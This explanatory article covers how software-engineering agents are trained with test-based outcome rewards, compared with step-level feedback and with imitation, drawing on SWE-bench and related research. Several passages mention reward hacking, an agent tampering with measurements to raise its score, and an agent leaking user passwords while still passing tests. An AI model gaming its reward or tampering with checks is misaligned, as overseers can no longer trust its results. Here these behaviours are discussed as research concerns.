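# Training software engineering agents by reinforcement learning on outcomes

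## What a software engineering agent is and how it is trained

A software engineering agent is a language model that changes a project's code on its own. It issues a command, reads the output, and decides what to do next, repeating this until it submits a change. Its task is usually to resolve an issue, which is a bug report or feature request filed against a repository (the folder that holds a project's code and its history). The agent starts with the text of the issue and a working copy of the repository, but is not told which files to open.

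Developers increasingly train these agents by reinforcement learning on outcomes. The agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each result, mostly by running tests, and training makes the behaviour that led to better scores more likely. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that the correctness of a whole sequence of steps is "ill-defined", whereas anyone can measure whether the tests pass or the program runs faster. However, a test suite checks only what somebody thought to test, and one score at the end of a long run reveals little about which steps mattered.

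### One run, from issue to patch

For example, a small Python library might have a function, `parse_date`, that turns text such as "3 May 2024" into a date. A user might file an issue saying that the function crashes on an empty string and should instead return `None`, Python's way of representing no value.

The agent's first command searches the repository for the function's name, and the output points to one file. The agent opens it and finds that the function splits the text at the spaces and takes the first piece. Empty text has no first piece. Before editing anything, the agent writes a short script that calls the function on an empty string and then on a string of three spaces. It runs the script, which crashes on the first call, so the agent has reproduced the bug. Now it edits the function: if the text equals the empty string, return `None`. It runs the script again. The first call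 works and the second crashes, because three spaces are not an empty string but have no pieces either. A second edit widens the check to any blank text, and the script runs to the end. The agent runs the project's 60 existing tests, sees them all pass, deletes its script and submits. The run took eleven commands and produced this change:

```
 def parse_date(text):
+    if not text.strip():
+        return None
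     parts = text.split()
     first = parts[0]
```

The lines with a plus sign are new. A set of code changes like this is called a patch. The full record of the run, with every action the agent took and every output it received, is called a trajectory.

Real runs follow a similar pattern. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) examined 286 runs in which GPT-4 Turbo solved its task. In every run, the agent began by either creating a file to reproduce the bug or searching for the relevant code. From the fifth command on, its most frequent actions were editing a file and running Python. The solved tasks took a median of 12 steps, while the unsolved ones averaged 21. Later agents are allowed longer runs. The agent in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) can take up to 80 turns.

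SWE-agent, built by Yang and colleagues, is a harness, the program around the model that supplies its tools, prompts and control loop. The model only writes text, and the harness extracts the command from that text, runs it and returns the output. SWE-agent shows a file 100 lines at a time and rejects any edit that introduces a syntax error. On the same 300 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% with SWE-agent and 11.0% with a plain Linux shell, so a score always reflects both the model and the harness. Training can account for this by using the same harness that will run the agent once it is deployed, as in the setting that *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes.

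### The tests that grade the patch

Four new tests check the behavior requested in the date parser issue. They call the function on an empty string, a blank string, a list of dates with an empty entry, and a data file with an empty date column. All four fail on the old code and pass after a correct change, so they are called fail-to-pass tests. The project's 60 existing tests must keep passing and are called pass-to-pass tests. The agent can run the existing tests at any time, but it does not see the four new ones, which the grader adds after submission.

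Both kinds of test are necessary. Suppose a careless patch returns `None` for any text the function cannot read. All four new tests pass, but an old test that expects an error for "32 May" now fails. Frontier models do make this sort of mistake. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) analysed runs by seven of them and attributed some failures to genuine regressions (damage to working behaviour) that the pass-to-pass tests had caught.

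The format comes from *SWE-bench* (2023), in which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues collected such tasks from existing projects instead of writing them. They gathered about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from 12 popular Python repositories and selected the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the test files. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one test go from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. A patch solves a task if it applies cleanly and all the associated tests pass. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution*, a survey from November 2026, still describes success in these terms.

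The date parser task is small but ordinary by the standards of SWE-bench. There, 60% of tasks have exactly one fail-to-pass test, though a few very large tasks raise the mean to 9.1. A median of 51 further tests check that existing behaviour still works. The codebases average 438,000 lines, far more than the invented library, and the developers' own fixes change about 33 lines on average. Some tasks have far fewer tests. Golubev and colleagues print one from DeepChem, a chemistry library, that has a one-line fix, a single fail-to-pass test and no pass-to-pass tests.

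An environment consists of a runnable copy of the repository, a task description and a verifier, which scores the result. Because some of the original SWE-bench tasks had vague issues or misleading tests, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks. According to *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025), professional developers vetted the set, with three annotators for each task. SWE-bench Verified was long the standard benchmark for software engineering agents. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of tasks an agent solves in one attempt; pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k attempts.

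### The formal picture

Golubev and colleagues write the agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions under incomplete information. At step t the environment is in a state z_t, which comprises the file system, the source code and any running processes. This state is hidden from the agent. The agent sends an action a_t, a command, and gets back an observation o_{t+1}, the text that the command printed. The first observation, o_0, contains the issue. All the agent has to go on is the history:

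h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_t)

The policy π(a_t | h_t) is the model seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action. Language models write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so the probability of a command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(a_t | h_t) = ∏_k π(a_{t,k} | h_t, a_{t,<k})

In the date parser run, h_4 holds the issue and the first four commands with their outputs, ending in the crash. Given this history, the policy assigns probability to many continuations, such as the narrow edit, the wider edit, another search, or a premature submission. The fact that three spaces also crash the function was part of the hidden state from the start, but it entered the history only because the agent's script went on to try them.

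A trajectory τ is the complete history of a finished run. The reward is zero at every step but the last, which makes it sparse, and the total reduces to one number:

R(τ) = 1 if the final patch passes the tests, and 0 otherwise

A patch that passes 63 of the date parser's 64 tests therefore gets 0. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected R(τ). Because R(τ) is always 0 or 1, that expectation is the probability that a run passes, so the objective is pass@1 on the training tasks. R(τ) is an outcome reward, which means it depends only on the final state, so a careful run and a lucky guess that produce the same patch get the same reward. Golubev and colleagues depart from this slightly by subtracting a penalty from the reward when a run exceeds a set number of steps.

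### Imitating runs and rewarding results

One way to train the policy is imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, which uses recorded trajectories that may come from people, a stronger model or the model's own earlier attempts. Training makes each recorded command more probable given the history before it, by minimising the sum of −log π(a_t | h_t) over the record. Every token has a target, so the model can learn even from tasks it could not yet solve. But training optimises for matching the record rather than for the result. If the recorded agent wrote the wide check at once, the loss penalises starting with the narrow edit, although both routes lead to the same patch. The model also learns to imitate detours in the record unless someone removes them first.

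The alternative is to let the model produce its own trajectories and reward the results. The verifier scores each run, and the update makes the actions in better-scoring runs more probable and those in worse-scoring runs less so. Two runs that reach a correct patch by different routes both score 1, and nobody has to judge which route was better. For this to work, the model must sometimes succeed. *SERA* (2026) notes that a model that starts too weak generates mostly failures and learns slowly or not at all. If no run on the date parser passes all 64 tests, every run scores 0 and the update has no basis for favoring one over another.

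Golubev and colleagues used both imitation and reinforcement learning. They started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters, which scored 11.4% on SWE-bench Verified, largely because it formatted its commands badly. Training it to imitate its own runs that had passed the tests raised the score to 20.5%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 39.0%. They did not test how much further imitation with the same amount of computation would have raised the score, so the results show that the whole method works but not how much of the second gain required reinforcement learning.

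### Test suites as judges before there were agents

The idea of letting tests decide is older than language models. Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues (2009), in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*, introduced the method later known as GenProg, which repairs programs by a kind of artificial evolution. It keeps a population of variants of the broken program, deletes, inserts and swaps statements, and favours the variants with the highest fitness:

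fitness = 1 × (passing tests that still pass) + 10 × (failing tests that now pass)

This formula would give the unrepaired date parser 60 points out of 100, whereas the agent's reward gives it zero. The method found repairs for all ten C programs in the experiment, in about three minutes per successful trial, although some repairs removed functions that no test covered. The tests guided the search for a repair but did not train a model, so the search started from scratch for each new bug.

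Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2021), in *Neural Program Repair with Execution-based Backpropagation*, used test results to train a neural network to repair programs. Earlier repair networks learned by imitating human patches token by token, which can favor a broken patch over a correct one. In an example from a Java mathematics library, the human fix replaced `-dim / 2` with `-0.5 * dim`. One generated patch, `-d * dim`, would not compile because `d` does not exist. Another, `-dim / 2d`, was equivalent to the human fix. The imitation loss was 0.1157 for the broken patch and 0.4224 for the correct one (lower is better), because the broken patch differs from the human text by one token and the correct one by three. Their system, RewardRepair, compiles and tests each candidate and uses the result to scale the imitation loss. Among its top 30 candidates per bug, 45.3% compiled, compared with 39%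 for the best earlier system.

Language models that write a whole program in one answer came next. *CodeRL* (2022) treats program writing as a reinforcement learning problem and defines the return, the quantity to maximise, by unit test results. *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) notes that one can judge whether code works only once it is complete, so no reward is available along the way. Later agents had the same difficulty. Unlike agents, these models wrote a single answer without running commands or seeing any output before it was scored.

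In early 2025, SWE-RL applied reinforcement learning to real repository issues but had the model write the whole patch in one pass. Multi-step training followed the same year. Golubev and colleagues trained an agent over the full loop of commands and outputs. Training for DeepSWE-Preview, a July 2025 agent unrelated to the 2026 DeepSWE benchmark, also covered the full loop. With test results as the only reward, this training raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 23.0% to 42.2%. The scale of training grew quickly. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-Coder was trained with 20,000 environments running in parallel.

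### How common outcome training is in late 2026

Research groups that publish their methods now routinely train agents on test results. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (October 2026) refines what it calls the "ordinary test-based reward" but still ranks every passing run above every failing one. Other papers from the same months also start from reinforcement learning and extend it. *SPROUT* (2026) applies it to longer tasks, and *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) trains agents across several harnesses. The method has also spread to related jobs, such as writing tests. *ExecCritic* (2026) trains a test-writing agent first to imitate a teacher's runs and then on rewards from executing the tests it writes.

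Smaller models now reach higher scores as well. In August 2026, *Agent Lightning v1.0* reported that reinforcement learning alone, with about 6,000 training examples, raised the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B from 41.8% to 56.4% on SWE-bench Verified. A year earlier, Golubev and colleagues had reached 39.0% with a model eight times the size, though Qwen3.5-9B already scored slightly higher than that before this training.

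It is harder to establish how much the leading commercial agents depend on outcome rewards. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic both stress reinforcement learning in connection with their coding products, Codex and Claude Code, but have published few details of the training. The *SERA* team, with one researcher, two engineers and two advisors, trained its agent by imitation rather than by reinforcement learning, which it judged was too unstable and needed too much infrastructure for a group of its size. The team allows, though, that reinforcement learning may be the only way to make further progress at the very frontier.

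## Why results are graded rather than steps

The usual case for rewarding results, that a trajectory's correctness is ill-defined but its outcome is measurable, rests on one sentence in *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*. The survey asserts this without arguing for it, and the assertion combines four claims of unequal strength:

- Many different runs end in acceptable patches.
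- Repositories record the patch and not the path to it.
- No local rule validates a debugging step in the way that a rule of inference validates a step in a proof.
- What a step is worth depends on who continues from it.

### Many routes and no record of them

The date parser issue has several good solutions. An agent could check for blank text before splitting it, or split first and return `None` if there are no pieces. It could reach either patch by writing a script to reproduce the crash or by only reading the function. All of these runs pass the same 64 tests.

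Because a task can be solved in many ways, a step that differs from a recorded run may be just as good, so steps can't be graded by comparing them with that run. They could still be graded in other ways. For example, a theorem can have many proofs, and a proof checker can verify every line of each one.

The pull requests behind SWE-bench contain the accepted changes and their tests but not the searches and failed attempts that came before. More data of this kind exists in mathematics, where *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) could use GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with a written solution to each. Recording developers at work could fill the gap in software data, and harnesses already record everything that agents do.

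Even with complete records of developers' work, someone would still have to judge which steps were good. Zhuo and Liu (2026), in *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent*, collected 408 trajectories from an agent that explored six real codebases to understand them. They point out that a trajectory shows what the agent did, but not why it chose a move, which evidence it trusted, or what it counted as enough understanding to stop. A model can imitate a recording of a developer's commands, but the recording leaves out the same information.

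### Why no rule can check a debugging step

*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) prints a proof that A → (B → A) holds for any propositions A and B. It runs like this:

1. A (assumption)
2. B (assumption, made while A holds)
3. A (from line 1)
4. B → A (from lines 2 and 3, which ends the assumption of B)

Every line of the proof comes with its justification, so a reader can check any line without knowing where the proof goes next. Later lines can't make a valid line invalid.

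Most commands in an agent's run are not claims that can be true or false. A search for `parse_date`, for example, is useful if its output points to the right file. Edits do commit the agent to a change, but they are no easier to judge in isolation. The narrow first edit in the date parser run would have failed as a final patch, but it exposed the crash on three spaces, which led the agent to the correct edit.

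The idea of a wrong step carries over badly from mathematics to programming. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first "major mistake" in each math solution, defined as a step that states something incorrect, or one after which the correct solution is out of reach "without undoing that step". The narrow edit was a major mistake by the second half of this definition, because the agent had to replace it, but replacing it took one command. Programmers constantly make changes they mean to undo, such as adding print statements or trying a quick fix to see what happens.

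Rules can check individual steps for narrower properties. For example, the SWE-agent harness checks for syntax errors. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) attaches a "contract" to each operation, an automatic check derived from the operation's declared types. Such checks can establish that a step is well formed but not that it helps. The paper also notes that the correctness of a single agent action, unlike that of a step in mathematics, is not clear-cut and must be estimated from eventual outcomes.

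Steps can be hard to grade in mathematics too. A word problem worked out in English is not a formal proof, and Uesato and colleagues had no reliable program for checking its steps, so they relied on people. They then discarded about 20% of the labelled data because some annotators disagreed too often with others and some problems were ambiguous. Debugging steps are harder still to grade, because most commands are neither right nor wrong.

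### What a step is worth

A step can still be more or less useful, and reinforcement learning has an exact way to express this. Let s be the situation before the step, meaning the history the agent has seen together with the current state of the files and processes. Let a be the step and π the policy that chooses every later step. The value of the step is the expected final reward:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ R(τ) | the agent takes a in s, then follows π ]

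Because R(τ) is 1 for a pass and 0 otherwise, Q^π(s, a) is the probability that the run passes.

Suppose that the agent working on the date parser is about to write its script. Script A calls the function on an empty string and on three spaces, while script B tries only the empty string. After A, 6 of 10 continuations pass. After B, only 3 of 10 pass, because the agent often submits the narrow edit when nothing has shown it to be inadequate. Now let a stronger agent take over at the same point. It thinks of blank text whichever script it inherits, and passes 9 times out of 10 either way. If these fractions are the true rates, the values are:

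| Agent that continues | Q after script A | Q after script B | Worth of choosing A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Stronger agent | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The repository, the tests and the step are the same in both rows, but writing the more thorough script is worth 0.3 to one agent and nothing to the other. A step's value therefore depends on the agent. It also changes during training, so a label that was accurate for last week's model may be wrong for this week's.

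The value also depends on the verifier. If the hidden tests called the function only on an empty string, the narrow edit would pass, and script A would no longer have the higher value, even for the weaker agent.

Research on mathematics uses both correctness and value, and labels them differently. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) notes that human labels for steps are 0 or 1, whereas its own automatically derived labels are percentages. *AutoPSV* (2024) includes a theorem about a model trained to predict final correctness. With optimal training, the model's score for a partial solution estimates its value, the likelihood of eventually reaching a correct answer. A true but irrelevant line would count as correct but might have a low value, and a false line might come shortly before a right answer.

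The survey is therefore right about correctness, in the sense that no standard sorts debugging steps into right and wrong ones regardless of what follows. But once a policy and a verifier are fixed, every step has a definite value, and anyone who can restart the agent from that point can estimate it, as several training methods do. The estimates are noisy. If the true rates are 0.6 for script A and 0.3 for script B, ten continuations from each would make B look at least as good as A about one time in eight.

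Some steps are also bad for every agent. Submitting before changing any code ends the run with the four new tests still failing, so its value is 0 for any agent. Rerunning the same command on unchanged files usually uses a turn and reveals nothing. These steps can be penalised without a theory of correct debugging. Other bad steps do not lower Q. For example, an agent that posts the user's passwords on a public website while fixing the parser can still pass all 64 tests.

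### The outcome is a proxy too

The passwords point to a weakness in the survey's contrast. The survey compares an ideal sequence of steps, which is hard to define, with what a test suite measures about the result, which is easy to define. But the ideal result is also hard to define. The user who filed the date parser issue wants a function that treats missing dates sensibly, runs fast enough, and is clear to the next person who reads it, and the tests cover only part of that.

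Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 50 papers on this problem in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*. They argue that correctness, security, efficiency and readability compete and are hard to reduce to one number. For example, a program can meet its functional requirements and still have a security flaw. For resolving issues, they still recommend using test results as the main reward wherever tests exist, with other signals only as a supplement, because success ultimately depends on whether the patch works.

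Replacing the tests with a learned judge does not remove the problem. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that scores from reward models and language-model judges are still proxies for the intended objective. Estimating the value of each step, Q, does not remove the problem either, because the estimate relies on the same verifier. If a test is wrong, the error carries over to the estimated value of every step that affects its result.

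It is more defensible to argue that results can be graded with tests that are easy to run and fairly accurate, while steps have no comparable proxy. The case for outcome rewards then depends on the quality of the tests. Uesato and colleagues suggest a similar rule of thumb, with outcome feedback for tasks that have a "reliable and complete evaluation metric" and process feedback for the rest.

An agent rewarded for the final score gains from anything that raises it, including tampering with the measurement. Uesato and colleagues also favour process feedback because, if people rate each action on its own merits, an action earns nothing extra for corrupting later measurements. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and the approach requires raters who understand the work. In their example of computer chip design, an optimiser can improve a layout using measured power consumption and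 area, but rating each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge.

### The comparison with mathematics

Uesato and colleagues ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of feedback on steps and feedback on results in a language task. They started from a 70-billion-parameter model and trained one version to imitate GSM8K's written solutions. They prompted another version with five worked examples, had it generate 96 solutions to each problem, and trained it to imitate those with the right final answer, over several rounds. At test time, each version answered by majority vote among 96 attempts. The version trained on written solutions got 22.3% of the final answers wrong, and the outcome-trained version got 23.5% wrong. The outcome-trained version needed only a few tokens of human labelling per problem, while the other needed hundreds.

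The reasoning differed more. When the final answer was correct, annotators still found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the outcome-trained version's solutions and 11.4% of the imitator's. These figures are rough. They fall to 7.9% and 4.8% if both annotators had to report the error, and rise to 31.7% and 18.0% if one was enough. In one example, the task is to work out how many face masks a man uses every two days. The model correctly finds that he uses six a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies by two and gets the right answer, 12.

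That experiment compared outcome rewards with imitation. To test step grading more directly, Uesato and colleagues trained two reward models, which score solutions, one on final-answer labels and the other on human labels of steps. When each was used to choose among the imitator's solutions, the final-answer error was nearly the same, 14.8% with the first model and 14.1% with the second. Among the solutions with correct answers, 4.4% of those chosen with the first model and 3.5% of those chosen with the second contained wrong steps. The first model agreed more with the human step labels (85%) than with final-answer labels (77%), the kind it had learned from.

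The model had learned from final answers much of what it would have learned from step labels. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. A coding agent can make a wrong edit, notice it, undo it and still pass the tests, so a passing result probably reveals less about the individual steps than a correct answer to a word problem does.

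Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman and colleagues, reported a clearer advantage for step labels. People checked each line of the model's solutions, and a verifier learned to predict their judgements. Lightman and colleagues found that this produced "much more reliable" reward models than training on outcomes, and released their labels as the PRM800K dataset. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) put the gain at about 8%. The gain came from choosing better among finished solutions, not from training the model that writes them. The paper by Lightman and colleagues also left open how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

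For a while, step rewards also seemed the natural thing to try next in training. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried them in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), arguing that a reward only at the end "may not be sufficient and efficient" for complex mathematics. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company instead trained a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by rewarding correct final answers and a prescribed format, with no constraint on its reasoning. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

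DeepSeek had also tried process reward models early in the project and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned model that scores steps also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the policy learns to score well without reasoning well. The scoring model must also be retrained to stay up to date.

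The first two reasons apply specifically to debugging steps, while the other two apply to any learned judge, whether it scores steps or results. DeepSeek excluded both kinds of judge from its reasoning tasks. It used a learned reward for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. The success of DeepSeek-R1 is therefore better evidence for using fixed rules instead of learned judges than for grading results instead of steps. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns of reward hacking when policies are trained directly on learned step scores.

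Gains in mathematics also do not transfer automatically to work on software repositories. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with rewards for mathematics, coding problems and logic. It scored 43.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base.

Work on mathematical reasoning still uses step labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains on a fifth of PRM800K and varying shares of outcome labels. But as *PRO-Step* (2026) observes, research on process rewards remains concentrated in formal reasoning, where researchers can use logic to determine whether a step is correct.

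### How much data each kind of feedback needs

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that learning from a fixed collection of recorded runs, each H steps long, takes no more data with outcome supervision than with process supervision, up to factors polynomial in H. Under outcome supervision the learner sees only the total reward R for each run, rather than the reward earned at every step. The result addresses the concern that outcome rewards, even if easier to define, might be so much less informative that an agent would need far more runs to learn from them.

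The proof turns one kind of data into the other. The learner takes half of the runs and fits a model r of the step rewards, choosing the one whose predictions add up most closely to the recorded totals:

minimise Σ_runs ( r(s_1, a_1) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R )²

It then uses the fitted model to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half, and passes the result to any algorithm that expects step rewards.

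The fitted model's errors on different steps could cancel out. It could rate one step 0.5 too high and a later one 0.5 too low, and still match every total. A new policy that took only the overrated step would then look better than it is. Jia and colleagues show that such cancellation cannot happen on a large scale in states that the recorded runs visit often. Runs enter and leave such a state by many routes, and the errors would have to cancel for nearly every combination of a route in and a route out. That is possible only if the accumulated error is almost the same on every route in, and almost the same on every route out.

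Their bound on how far the fitted model can misjudge a policy π, up to a constant and with probability at least 1 − δ, is:

error ≤ H^(3/2) × √( C × log(N/δ) / n )

Here n is the number of runs and N is the number of candidate reward models. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio between how often π takes some action in some state and how often the recorded policy did. If π takes an action in some state ten times as often as the recorded policy did, C is at least 10.

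Polynomial growth can still be large. To keep this bound fixed, the number of runs, n, has to grow with the cube of the number of steps, H. Going from 12 steps, the median for SWE-agent's solved tasks, to the 80 turns that Golubev and colleagues allow would multiply n by almost 300. This cubic growth is an upper limit, and Jia and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could lower it.

The theorem also assumes that the true reward is among the N candidates and that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A coding agent sees only part of the state and acts on its history. One can treat the whole history as the state, but then two runs that have differed once never share a state again. The reassuring part of the theorem depends on runs sharing states, and without this C becomes enormous. Jia and colleagues make this point about language models whose state is the text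 so far. For example, if a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of 80 choices in a run, it is 2^80, or about 10^24, times as likely to produce that run.

This result concerns a fixed collection of runs, but agents in training also collect new runs as they learn. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies that case. It finds that outcome rewards are again almost as good as step rewards when a suitable measure of coverage is small, with a bound within a factor of about H of the one for a standard algorithm that sees step rewards. But it also constructs problems only two steps long in which about d² runs are enough for a given accuracy if the learner sees both rewards, where d is the dimension of the reward function, while the number grows exponentially in d if the learner sees only their sum. Fitting a reward model first and exploring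 afterwards can fail altogether, because a wrong model may steer the agent away from the runs that would correct it.

Another reason for caution in applying either result to software is that process supervision in both papers reveals the true reward earned at each step. An agent graded only by the final tests earns zero at every step before the last, so revealing those rewards would add no information. A person who comments that script A was a good idea is giving something closer to an estimate of how much that step improved the agent's chances of success.

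Jia and colleagues have a separate theorem about that kind of feedback. The advantage of a step under a policy μ is its value minus the average value of the steps that μ would take in the same situation:

A^μ(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s), where V^μ(s) = Σ_a μ(a | s) Q^μ(s, a)

The expected total of these advantages over a run of another policy π equals π's score minus μ's score. Since μ's score is constant, the policy with the highest expected total also has the best final results, whichever μ is used. In practice, the advantage estimates must be accurate in every situation a new policy might reach.

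Using Q itself as the step reward lacks this guarantee, and Jia and colleagues construct a case in which it leads to a policy at least 1/3 worse than the best. With this reward, an agent can score more by taking extra steps than by making success more likely. Ten commands in a situation where 60% of runs pass would collect 6 points, while two commands that lead to a 90% chance of passing would collect 1.8.

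The choice of μ still affects which steps get credit. If μ is the stronger agent in the date parser example, scripts A and B both have an advantage of zero, so when a weaker agent writes script B and then fails, all the blame falls on its later steps. If μ is the weaker agent itself, and it writes each script half the time, script A has an advantage of +0.15 and script B has an advantage of −0.15.

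## Deciding how much to imitate before rewarding results

An agent that never passes the tests learns nothing from outcome rewards, so many developers train it to imitate recorded runs before rewarding results. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* describes imitation as a necessary first stage. Yet DeepSWE-Preview reached 42.2% on SWE-bench Verified without imitation, and the *SERA* team reached 49.5% from the same starting model with imitation alone. How much to imitate depends on what the model can already do and on which runs it copies.

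### What imitation copies

The imitation loss sums −log π over every token the recorded agent wrote, with equal weight on each. Command outputs appear in the history but add no terms to the loss. In the date parser run, whether the patch passes depends on a few tokens that widen the check from an empty string to any blank text. Each of those tokens has the same weight in the loss as a token in the command that deletes the script.

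The usual safeguard is rejection fine-tuning. Developers sample runs, discard those whose patches fail the tests, and train the model to imitate the rest. The runs can come from the model itself or from a stronger model. A stronger model used this way is called the teacher, and the model being trained is called the student.

Passing the tests is a loose filter. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) examined the passing runs of two teachers. Depending on the teacher, 7.6% or 9.3% of these runs had used all 100 turns without finishing normally and happened to leave the code in a state that passed. Between 7% and 9% of the file views showed text that the agent had already seen. A student that imitates these runs learns to repeat itself and to keep going until it has no turns left. The filter also discards the hardest material, since the teachers never passed on 65% to 70% of the tasks.

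Another gap is that the recordings contain the teacher's mistakes but not the student's, and better filtering can't fix this. If the student makes an edit the teacher would never have made, it has to continue from a history unlike any it trained on.

### How small errors add up

If a student has a 2% chance at each step of making an error it never recovers from, its chance of avoiding such an error for a whole run is 0.98^n, where n is the number of steps. That is about 78% for 12 steps, 36% for 50, and 20% for 80.

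*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves a limit on how much a student's errors can compound when it imitates an expert. Let ε be the probability that the student acts differently from the expert in the situations the expert visits, and let each step of a T-step run cost between 0 and 1. The student's total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. One factor of T arises because the student can make an error at any step, and the other because an early error can affect every later step. With a 2% error rate and no recovery, a 50-step run spends about 19 steps off course on average, and a 100-step run spends about 57, three times as many.

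A coding agent is scored once at the end of a run rather than at every step, so a failed run loses one point whether the agent went wrong at step 3 or step 40. If an imitating agent errs with probability ε at each of T steps, its pass rate therefore falls by at most Tε. With 50 steps and a 2% error rate, Tε equals 1, so the bound still allows the pass rate to fall to zero.

Recovery from errors matters more. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the extra cost over T steps is at most uTε, where ε is the student's error rate in the situations it reaches, if a single wrong step adds at most u to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards. For many coding errors, u is small. The narrow edit in the date parser run, for instance, required one more command. The paper's training method, DAgger, lets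 the student act, asks the expert what it would have done in each situation the student reached, adds the answers to the training data, and repeats. Reinforcement learning also trains on situations the agent reaches, but it needs only a test suite, not an expert to consult.

### Why imitation can still work over long runs

Ross and Bagnell take the error rate ε as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, ask how quickly the error shrinks as the student sees more recordings, and find that the number of recordings needed does not have to grow with the length of the run. For a pass-or-fail reward, their result implies that with probability at least 1 − δ:

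teacher's pass rate − student's pass rate ≤ √( 2 log(N/δ) / n )

N is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of recorded runs. The number of steps does not appear.

The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so adding up −log π over the tokens gives −log of the probability of the run. Minimising this sum as the loss therefore fits the distribution of whole runs, not just single steps. If student and teacher produce nearly the same distribution of runs, they must also pass the tests nearly equally often. In effect, the error per step falls as the recorded runs get longer, so a 2% error rate at 12 steps would be lower at 50. Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. The student's shortfall stayed the same or shrank slightly as runs got longer. In simplified tests on text generation, length again made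 little difference, though the results were less clear.

Coding agents meet two of the result's three main conditions, since one network chooses the action at every step and the total reward does not grow with the length of the run. The third condition is that the student could in principle reproduce the teacher's policy exactly, which is doubtful when a model with 32 billion parameters imitates one ten times its size. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that without this condition errors can again grow with length. In their construction, some policy the student could represent is within a squared distance ε² of the teacher, but next-token training picks one whose squared distance is of order ε² times the length. They prove that no objective that sums a loss per token can avoid this in the worst case, and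 they give distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student as an example of where it may happen.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) finds that methods that consult the expert during training, such as DAgger, can't improve on plain imitation in the worst case. So compounding error is a real risk when a small student imitates a large teacher, but it doesn't prove that imitation fails on long tasks in general. Imitation also has a more basic limit, because even when all the conditions hold, the student is guaranteed only to come close to the teacher's pass rate, not to exceed it.

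### Two agents from one starting model

DeepSWE-Preview and the SERA agent both started from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, and took opposite routes.

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning on 4,500 tasks, which took six days on 64 H100 GPUs. In each iteration the agent made eight attempts at each of 64 tasks. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if its patch passed a selection of the tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. After 200 iterations the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 23% to 42.2%, and it solved 71.0% of the benchmark's tasks at least once in 16 attempts. It also began writing scripts for edge cases and looking for the project's existing tests, although the evidence is a handful of examples.

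The same developers tried reinforcement learning on four versions of Qwen3-32B that had first imitated runs by Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Claude Sonnet 4. None improved in 100 iterations. This is direct but weak evidence that a warm start can hinder reinforcement learning. The four models were slightly weaker than SWE-agent-LM-32B, which scores 40.2%, so their starting scores may have been close to DeepSWE-Preview's final score. They may have had little left to learn from those tasks, or imitation may have made their attempts too similar to earn different rewards. Together AI cautions that this might not be a negative result.

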